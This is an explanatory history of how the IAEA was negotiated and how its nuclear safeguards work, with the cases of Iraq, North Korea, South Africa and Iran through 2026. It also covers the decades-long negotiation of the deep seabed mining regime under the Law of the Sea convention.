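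The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined for the second round of talks, which ran from 27 February to 18 April 1956 in Washington. The twelve governments kept the structure of the earlier draft but wrote much more detailed inspection rules, based on the agreements the United States was already signing with its customers. All twelve voted for the text, though Australia, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union reserved their positions on parts of it.

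The third round was a conference of 82 states, which opened at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956. The UN provided the building and services, but the conference was not a UN body. The conference rules favoured the existing draft, because an amendment needed two-thirds support and delegates had only eight working days to submit one. Even so, about half of the amendments put to a vote passed. The conference approved the Statute on 23 October, and 70 states signed it three days later.

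Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, thought this was a better way to write a treaty than drafting one in a General Assembly committee. They recommended that a small group including the most interested states prepare the text and report to the Assembly as it worked. A full conference could then change the text only by a two-thirds vote. This method is efficient, but it gives the drafting states a large advantage, and Bechhoefer and Stein had worked for the most powerful of them.

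The Americans' choice of whom to invite also mattered. They limited the invitation to members of the UN and its agencies, which excluded the People's Republic of China and East Germany. The Soviet Union objected to China's exclusion but did not make its own participation depend on China's inclusion, and China did not join the IAEA until 1984.

The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, a little over three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. By then 26 states had ratified it, including several whose ratification it required. Within days of the signing, Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising and Britain, France and Israel had invaded Egypt, but neither crisis stopped the ratifications.

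### Who would run the agency

Bechhoefer and Stein call the makeup of the Board of Governors the most difficult question before the conference. The negotiators wanted a small Board to have most of the power, since a few states would supply nearly all the material. They considered weighting each state's vote by its contribution, but found no good way to compare contributions such as uranium ore and technical advice. They also rejected naming permanent members, because nobody could predict which states would lead in nuclear technology decades later.

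India's delegation found a formula that avoided both problems. The outgoing Board would choose the five states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which in 1956 were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. It would also choose the most advanced state in each region that the first five did not cover, which meant Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Three more seats would go to smaller uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, would elect the other ten of the 23 governors.

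The eight-state draft had only 16 governors, six of them elected. It also reserved seats for states that actually contributed material or assistance, but the twelve dropped this condition. Denmark and Iran proposed an amendment to make the Board consider contributions again, then withdrew it. The leading states therefore kept their seats even though little material ever passed through the agency.

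African and Asian governments tried to gain more seats at the conference, and one of their amendments failed on a tied vote. The American and Soviet delegates both argued against changing the formula, saying that it was a compromise that would be hard to replace. Other efforts to strengthen the General Conference were more successful, as the votes recorded by Bechhoefer and Stein show:

| Amendment | Proposed by | For | Against | Abstaining |
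|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Conference may discuss any matter under the Statute and make recommendations | Indonesia, Pakistan | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| General Conference may decide matters that the Board refers to it | Indonesia, Pakistan | 63 | 1 | 14 |
| General Conference must approve the Board's choice of Director General | Indonesia, Pakistan | 77 | 1 | 1 |
| General Conference sets the agency's general policy | Poland | 24 | 37 | 18 |
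| More Board seats for Africa and the Middle East | Liberia | 15 | 31 | 20 |
| More Board seats for Africa and the Middle East | Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Syria | 26 | 26 | 18 |

The Conference's new powers were modest. The first amendment copied the UN Charter's wording on the General Assembly, but Britain had it changed so that the Conference would address recommendations to "the membership" and not to particular members. The Conference also approves the budget, but if it disagrees with the Board's proposal, it can only send the proposal back with comments. The Board appoints inspectors, approves inspection agreements and decides whether a state has broken them.

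The poorer states won two concessions on the Board. All six elected seats on the commission that prepared the agency's opening went to Asian, African and Latin American countries. The Statute also allowed for a review of its terms after five years, but too few members wanted one when the time came. India's formula has lasted, and by 1997 the Board had grown to 35 members under the same principle.

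### What members had to accept

Inspection took up about half of the conference's debates, and most of the opposition came from India. India wanted each state to negotiate its own inspection terms with the agency, which could be weaker than those in the Statute. It also wanted to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in its reactor. France, which had resented earlier American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, supported India on uranium.

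India's third objection was to a clause in the draft that let the agency take custody of plutonium from used fuel if a state had no immediate need for it. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, argued that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's planned headquarters, control the economic future of the countries they helped. The Americans replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time, so without the clause many countries would build up stocks of bomb material.

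France and Switzerland worked out a compromise. States could keep the plutonium they needed for research or for reactors they were running or building, under continued inspection, and would deposit the rest with the agency. Natural uranium stayed within the system. India reasonably complained that the rules were unfair because they would bind countries that needed help but not those that already had bombs. The Soviet delegate made the same point, but his government still voted for the Statute.

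So many governments could accept these rules partly because joining the agency did not in itself subject a state to them. Bechhoefer and Stein found only two general duties of membership. Members had to pay a share of the administrative budget, and they were supposed to share whatever information they judged helpful. Inspectors could enter only if a state accepted the agency's help or requested inspection, either alone or jointly with a supplier. The United States and the Soviet Union did not expect to need help, so they could join without opening any plants to inspection.

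The Statute also settled the dispute over the veto largely on Soviet terms. No state has a veto on the Board, which can find a violation, cut off the agency's help and demand its materials back, but the Board cannot force a state to return them. For anything stronger, it depends on the Security Council, where the veto applies. Fischer notes that the Soviet Union proposed this link to the Council and that Baruch had tried to avoid it. The negotiators also dropped a clause, which the Soviet Union opposed, that would have given the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over disputes.

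Thailand, apparently with American encouragement, proposed letting any state ask the agency to inspect any of that state's nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection. The conference accepted the proposal anyway. The committee editing the text late one night did not bother to add a rule for recovering the cost of these inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

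## How does nuclear inspection work, and where has it failed?

The 1956 Statute gave the IAEA a right to inspect, but not a method for detecting that a few kilograms of plutonium had left a plant that handles tonnes of it. The agency developed one that resembles a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material, inspectors count and measure it, and the agency checks whether the books balance. The agency's safeguards consist of this accounting, monitoring and inspections.

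Safeguards work well on material that a state has declared. They missed Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s because Iraq kept nearly all of the programme separate from its declared material. In North Korea and Iran, inspectors found signs of undeclared work, but neither the agency nor the Security Council could make either government cooperate.

### Counting, measuring and sealing

A state first declares its nuclear material and where it is kept, then reports each receipt, shipment and loss. It also gives inspectors the design of each plant so they can walk through the building and look for pipes or rooms missing from the drawings.

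On a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count the containers and check their serial numbers. They also measure the contents of some containers, because an operator could have swapped the plutonium for something else. Portable detectors pick up the gamma rays and neutrons that nuclear material gives off. When inspectors need more accuracy, they send small samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna.

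Inspectors rarely need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator has emptied four of them to get 8 kg. If inspectors measure 105 cans at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. The operator could instead get the 8 kg by taking 40 grams from every can. Inspectors could then discover the theft by measuring any one can, but only with an instrument precise enough to detect a 2% difference.

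Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material again. After measuring a container's contents, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open and restore without leaving a trace. Cameras record what happens in the room between visits. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing odd, the old measurement still holds. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If it lapses, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

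The agency's goal is to notice the loss of one significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state could make a bomb, before the state has had time to make it. The deadline is shorter for material that needs less processing:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
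| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some critics consider these quantities too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could build one with less. The agency's figure allows for material lost in manufacturing, which makes more sense for a country's first bomb than for later ones.

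### The mathematics of a missing 8 kilograms

Cans are easy to count, but plants that dissolve fuel or press powder into pellets handle plutonium in bulk. There, the operator periodically measures everything in the plant, and the agency calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 45 kg, it should have 55 kg left. If the operator and inspectors find 54.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for.

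A gap of 0.8 kg can arise without theft, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. The result is almost never exactly zero, so inspectors need to know how large a gap measurement error alone could produce.

This calculation assumes that errors in the whole balance follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If nothing is missing, the result will exceed 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so an alarm set at that level has a 5% false alarm rate. If somebody has taken 8 kg, the results will cluster around 8 kg. To catch the theft 95% of the time, the alarm level has to be at least 1.645σ below 8 kg. Both conditions hold only if 8 kg is at least 3.29σ, so σ can be no more than about 2.4 kg.

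Suppose the error is 1% of the material in the balance. The plant in the example balances 100 kg (its opening stock plus its receipts), so σ is 1 kg and the alarm is set at about 1.6 kg. A gap of 0.8 kg is unremarkable, but a theft of 8 kg would almost certainly set off the alarm.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium from used fuel each year. For a plant that balances that amount annually, σ is 80 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only a loss of at least about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If the operator took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. At 1% error, accounting alone meets the goal only for plants that balance up to about 243 kg a year.

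Balancing the books every month lowers the detectable loss to 22 kg, because each balance then covers only about 667 kg. But the operator can spread the theft over several months, and twelve tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give a 46% chance of at least one. Repeated weighing also doesn't average out some errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly high.

Plutonium accounting can leave large gaps even in a country that nobody suspects of building a bomb. In 2003 the Japanese government acknowledged that the country's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had recovered about 200 kg less plutonium than expected over 25 years, roughly 3% of the total. Officials later attributed most of the difference to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much the fuel had contained.

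At large plants the agency therefore relies heavily on cameras, seals, radiation monitors at the exits and inspectors who stay on site. These can reveal that somebody opened a valve or moved a container even when the loss is too small to show up in the accounts. Neither these measures nor the accounting can cover a plant that inspectors don't know about.

### From one small reactor to a whole country

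The IAEA developed this system slowly, usually after something had gone wrong. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries limited the agency's role when nuclear energy was doing well and expanded it after accidents and violations.

For its first few years the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", according to Fischer's 1987 article *Looking back*. Suppliers such as the United States carried out whatever inspections there were of their exports. The Cold War had also split the Board of Governors, which spent week-long sessions arguing over who should represent China. A Japanese request for natural uranium in 1958 led the agency to start writing safeguards rules. The first set, in 1961, covered only small reactors, which were nearly all that most countries had. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

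American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, as relations improved after the Cuban missile crisis. Utilities were also starting to order large power reactors, and the United States wanted the agency to take over inspecting its exports. In 1965 the agency adopted broader rules, which it soon extended to reprocessing and fuel plants. But these rules applied only to particular plants or shipments, so a state could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another reactor without them.

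France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and governments expected more countries to follow. Inspecting individual plants could not prevent that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, covers whole countries instead. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

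These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them. All the other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

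The agency's members settled the standard inspection agreement in 1971, and the first agreements took effect in 1972. Countries with large civilian industries, such as West Germany and Japan, worried that inspectors would disrupt production or learn commercial secrets. They secured a rule that limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information to help it decide where.

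West Germany and Japan also complained that their American and British competitors would escape inspection. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open civilian plants to inspectors, and the other three nuclear-weapon states later made their own offers. Under these voluntary agreements, the state lists the plants it is willing to open and the agency chooses a few to inspect. The state can also withdraw material from safeguards. For these five countries, the agency therefore reports only that material in the selected plants stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn as the agreements allow, as Nuclear Engineering International notes.

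Inspecting these plants does little to limit arsenals, because the five states may keep their weapons programmes entirely outside the system. The offers were a political concession to the states that had to accept full inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and still accept inspections only at particular plants, as the 1965 rules provided.

### Iraq: the material was all there

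Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted full safeguards by 1972. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the Security Council ordered it that April to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in the country. Within months, inspectors had uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Iraq mainly used giant electromagnets, a method the United States had tried during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had not entered because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

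Inspectors initially failed to detect the programme. Their accounting was correct for the declared material, but almost all of the programme was outside the accounts. They found it only after governments and a defector provided intelligence and the inspectors received powers that no state would normally grant.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. It planned to extract the uranium between inspections, which would have tested the inspectors' accounting, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, though perhaps too late to prevent a bomb.

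### North Korea: the inspectors were right

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't accept inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency had begun checking such statements more aggressively after the surprise in Iraq, and inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant to collect traces of plutonium.

Inspectors could date the traces because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, steadily decays into another element, americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when somebody last purified the plutonium. The samples gave several different dates, which meant that North Korea had reprocessed fuel more than once and probably had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores.

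The agency demanded a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until the deal collapsed in late 2002, when North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after the test.

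Safeguards had therefore detected the false declaration within months, more than thirteen years before the test, but enforcement failed. The 1994 agreement did halt plutonium production for eight years, though it owed more to American bargaining than to the Council or the treaty. Inspectors returned for a time and left again in 2009. One of the IAEA's goals in *Safeguards in 2025* is to maintain "enhanced readiness to return" if North Korea asks.

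### South Africa: checking a state that has disarmed

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six bombs from highly enriched uranium, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk made the programme public in March 1993.

Inspectors then had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its uranium. They used years of operating records to compare the declared stock with what the country's enrichment plant could have produced. They also interviewed staff, visited former weapons sites and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. The agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's production.

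Inspectors could not prove that no nuclear material was missing in South Africa. Small measurement errors add up over years of production, just as they do in a large plutonium plant, and the government had destroyed many of its weapons documents before the inspectors arrived. Their conclusion that South Africa had disarmed is credible largely because the government gave them far more access than its agreement required and had little reason to hide a bomb it no longer wanted. The case shows that inspectors can check disarmament after the fact if the government wants them to succeed, but it is little evidence of what they could establish in a country that resists.

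### The Additional Protocol

Governments concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that inspectors had to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can sign in addition to its existing one.

A state with a protocol in force has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its research on the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors may visit these places, though they still can't search the country at will. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They may also take environmental samples like the ones that exposed North Korea. These powers make it harder to hide a whole programme, because the state would also have to hide where a secret enrichment plant gets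 its uranium, equipment and trained people.

Signing a protocol is voluntary, and many states have declined. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had full agreements, and 137 of those also had a protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137. It was still checking most of the others for undeclared material. Where a state has no protocol, the agency can vouch only for the material the state has declared.

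Some countries with almost no nuclear material have an older arrangement that suspends most inspections. The IAEA now refuses to draw any conclusion about countries that have not updated this arrangement.

The IAEA's inspectorate is small for this job. The agency employs roughly 2,500 people, and only a few hundred are inspectors. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million is for verification. That is about €130,000 for each location inspected in 2024.

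The secretariat had asked for enough to keep up with inflation, but member states froze the budget at its 2025 level, even though the amount of material under safeguards grows every year. Some states also pay late. According to the EU, members still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions, nearly a third of what the agency had billed them for 2025.

### What happens after a violation

If inspectors find a violation, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement and calls on it to correct the violation. It can then report the state to all agency members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also report a state without proof that material was diverted, if the agency cannot verify that none was. This matters because inspectors cannot gather proof if a state keeps them out.

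The Council then decides whether to impose sanctions, which any of its five permanent members can veto. The Board first reported Iran to the Council in 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, imposed a series of sanctions with Russian and Chinese support. Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in a 2015 deal with six powers, including all five permanent members, and the Council lifted the sanctions.

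The United States left that deal in 2018. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, along with a rule that requires states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA told its Board in June 2025 that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful.

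### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the inspection never took place. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

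Before the attacks, the agency knew a great deal about Iran's uranium. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This fits a warning by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, cited in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, which takes little additional work to reach from 60%.

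The agency no longer knows where this uranium is. As the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that July, its goal is to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026, inspectors had not verified the stock for seventeen months. They can still study satellite images. Those from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

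Several attempts to bring inspectors back have failed. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November after another critical vote by the Board. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. In June, American and Iranian officials signed an outline agreement to end it, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the fighting started again, and inspectors did not return to the bombed sites.

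On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The procedure was the same as in 2006, but this time two permanent members of the Council, Russia and China, sided with Iran. They voted against the referral, along with Niger, and issued a joint statement with Iran saying that it had no legal basis. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that their opposition makes action by the Council unlikely. Grossi again asked Iran for access when the Council met on 27 October, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic.

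In November the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan plant. It still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the previous quarter.

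Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also worries that information from inspections could leak, and it complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not ask for inspections until it condemned the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

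Part of this complaint is reasonable. The IAEA's General Conference has declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and a list of where a country keeps its uranium would help anyone planning to bomb those sites. But Iran's safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections. Damage to the sites can't explain the refusal either, because the agency reported in June 2026 that Iran was also keeping inspectors out of ten facilities, other than Bushehr, that the 2025 strikes had not hit.

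Iran shows both kinds of failure. Inspectors found the undeclared traces, though many years after the suspected work, and they measured the declared uranium closely until the war. Neither the Board's findings nor the Council's sanctions persuaded Iran to explain the traces, and after the bombing it stopped most inspections. The lack of enforcement now hampers detection too. If Iran moved some of the uranium to a secret plant today, the IAEA might be unable to detect it.

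## Why did the seabed regime take 27 years, and why is the United States still outside it?

In November 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN proposed putting the deep seabed under international control, and the resulting regime entered into force in November 1994. Governments spent much of those 27 years arguing over how to divide the profits of deep seabed mining, though no company had mined there commercially, and none has since. The United States fought hardest over the terms and won nearly every point in 1994. It remains outside the regime because the Senate has never voted on the treaty, and it is now processing mining applications under its own law.

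### Malta's proposal

Potato-shaped lumps called nodules lie scattered over parts of the ocean floor, several kilometres down. They contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), they form over millions of years as minerals build up around a hard core such as a shark's tooth.

On 1 November 1967 the ambassador, Arvid Pardo, told the Assembly's First Committee that the nodules held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the rate the world was then using it. The estimate came from John Mero, an American mining engineer. Pardo warned that the few countries with the technology would divide the seabed among themselves and put weapons on it. He proposed a treaty that would make the seabed the common heritage of mankind, and an agency that would control all activity there and spend the proceeds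 mainly on poor countries.

Pardo expected the agency to take in about $6 billion a year by 1975 if governments created it by 1970. That was roughly what rich countries then gave in aid. But the forecast assumed that coastal states would keep only a narrow strip of seabed, which would have left the agency much of the world's offshore oil.

Governments quickly agreed to ban nuclear weapons on the seabed. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972. The rules for seabed minerals took more than 22 years longer to enter into force.

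### Two votes in the Assembly

The Assembly set up a committee of 35 states in December 1967 to study the seabed. A year later it replaced this with a permanent Seabed Committee, which had grown to 91 members by the end of 1971.

Developing countries worried that mining would start before any rules existed. On 15 December 1969, in resolution 2574 D (XXIV), the Assembly declared that states and companies must not exploit the area until there was an international regime. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and most other industrial countries voted against it, so almost none of the countries able to mine the area supported the moratorium.

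The Declaration of Principles, resolution 2749 (XXV) of 17 December 1970, had much wider support, passing by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions, mostly from the Soviet bloc. It declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources were the common heritage of mankind, ruled out claims to any part of that seabed, and called for a treaty to set up the regime.

The United States voted for the Declaration but regarded the common heritage as a principle that a future treaty would define. Many developing countries considered it a rule already in force. Governments still disagree, and American mining applications depend on the answer.

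### One conference, one package

On the day it adopted the Declaration, the Assembly called a conference for 1973. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened that December and held eleven sessions over nine years, with about 160 states taking part. It dealt with nearly every use of the ocean, including fishing, pollution and the passage of warships through straits.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted free passage for their navies, coastal states wanted wide fishing zones, and developing countries wanted a share of the seabed. Delegates agreed to negotiate all of these issues as a single package. A government that conceded on one issue could then count on its gains on others, because no country would be able to ratify only the parts it liked.

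The conference also had a "gentleman's agreement" not to vote on substantive matters until it had exhausted every effort to reach consensus. Committee chairmen wrote draft texts on their own authority and revised them when a change seemed to have wide support. The agreement protected the minority of industrial states, much as consensus had protected the Soviet Union in the space committee. It also meant that the whole treaty had to wait for its hardest part, the seabed, although delegates had settled most questions about navigation and fishing by the late 1970s.

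The package also made the shared seabed much less valuable. It gave each coastal state the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore, and sometimes farther out. These areas held nearly all the known offshore oil and gas, so the common heritage was left mainly with nodules. Many of the governments that demanded a share of the deep seabed had also voted to give themselves these more valuable coastal resources.

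### The disputed mining system

The developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted an international authority that would do all the mining itself. Countries with mining companies wanted one that did little more than issue licences. In 1976 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, backed a compromise in which private companies would mine alongside an international company, the Enterprise. He also offered to help finance the Enterprise.

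Under the compromise, a company applying for a site had to survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company mined the other. The company could not know which half it would keep, so it had no reason to make one worse than the other, but it had to pay for exploring a competitor's site.

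The treaty's parties would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. They would divide the cost in the same proportions as the UN budget, of which the United States then paid a quarter. Companies would also have to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equipment on the open market. American companies regarded this as a forced transfer of technology, and American officials worried about technology with military uses.

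Countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Canada, Chile, Zambia and Zaire, wanted to keep nodules from flooding the market. The convention therefore limited nickel production from the seabed for 25 years, using a formula based on world demand:

production ceiling = growth in annual nickel consumption over the five years before mining starts + 60% of the growth since then

If consumption rose by 20,000 tonnes every year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would have been 100,000 + 12,000 = 112,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had priority for 38,000 tonnes, leaving 74,000 for everyone else. A single mine could produce up to 46,500 tonnes, so two private mines could not both have produced the maximum. By the tenth year the ceiling would have reached 220,000 tonnes.

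The negotiators also set out in detail what miners would pay. A company owed $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of its contract. Once production began, it could pay either 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits. Delegates tested figures like these on a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated the costs and profits of a hypothetical mine.

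Some of the enthusiasm for mining rested on a CIA cover story. In the summer of 1974, while delegates were meeting in Caracas, a ship linked to the businessman Howard Hughes was raising a sunken Soviet submarine in the Pacific under the pretence of mining nodules. But several Western consortia did spend heavily on exploration, and one lifted hundreds of tonnes of nodules in a trial in 1978.

### The vote of April 1982

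By August 1980 the conference had an almost complete draft and expected to finish the next year. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981. In March, just before the planned final session, his administration replaced the leaders of the American delegation and announced a review of the whole text.

The review took most of a year. In January 1982 Reagan said most of the treaty was acceptable but the seabed chapter had to change. He wanted a stronger American say in the Authority's decisions, assured access for qualified companies and no compulsory transfer of technology. He also objected to the amendment rules, under which a review conference could start rewriting the system fifteen years after mining began, and changes ratified by three-quarters of the parties would bind the rest.

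The conference made some concessions, including protection for companies that had already invested in exploration. The United States thought these were insufficient and asked for a vote. On 30 April 1982 delegates adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting no, mostly for reasons that had little to do with mining. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany abstained, while France and Japan voted in favour.

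That vote ended eight years of consensus and left the convention without the country that had the most mining companies. Reagan sent Donald Rumsfeld to urge allied governments not to sign. In March 1983 he announced that the United States would still follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, and proclaimed an American 200-mile zone. The convention had failed as a single package, because a state outside it could claim the parts it liked as customary law and reject the rest.

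Expected revenue explains much of the fight. Governments' positions on the production ceiling depended on whether they sold or bought the metals, and the longest arguments were about who would pay whom. But money does not explain all of American policy in 1982, because by then the companies had lost some of their enthusiasm. The administration also feared the precedent of an international body that could mine, tax and redistribute, and would probably have objected even if the sums had been small.

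### What the 1994 Agreement changed

Metal prices fell in the 1980s, mines on land met demand, and the seabed mining consortia stopped most of their work. By the end of the decade, commercial seabed mining was no longer expected before the next century. Governments had much less to dispute now that mining was a distant prospect, the Soviet bloc was collapsing, and many developing countries had turned towards market economics.

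In July 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks among a few dozen governments on repairing the seabed chapter. The talks gained a deadline on 16 November 1993, when Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify the convention, which meant it would enter into force exactly a year later. (The convention reached the necessary number before the 1994 Agreement, although the Congressional Research Service has written that it did so only afterwards.) Almost all the sixty were developing countries. Unless the chapter changed, they would have an Authority without the mining companies or the governments that could pay for it.

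On 28 July 1994 the Assembly adopted the Agreement on implementing the seabed chapter by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Despite its name, the Agreement rewrote the chapter. It overrides the convention wherever the two conflict, and any state that has joined the convention since then has had to accept both. Its main changes were these:

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
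| The Enterprise | Parties finance its first mine | Parties owe it nothing, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies must sell to the Enterprise if it cannot buy elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of a contract | No fixed fee until commercial production begins |
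| Later changes | Three-quarters of parties can bind the rest after a review | That power no longer applies |

The Agreement also required the Authority to keep its costs low and to set up its organs only as needed. The paired sites and the principle of common heritage remained in place.

The greatest change was to voting in the Council, the Authority's 36-state executive body. Four seats go to large consumers of the metals, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, four to major exporters, six to developing countries with special interests, and eighteen to states from a spread of regions. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a "chamber", and the developing countries in the other two groups together form a fourth. A decision on substance normally needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it, so three states in a four-member chamber can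 block a decision that the other 33 support.

One of the consumers' seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force, if that state wants it. That state was the United States, which will keep its claim to the seat even if China's economy overtakes its own. The IAEA's founders had rejected permanent board seats because the leading states might change, but the seabed negotiators accepted that risk in the hope that the United States would join.

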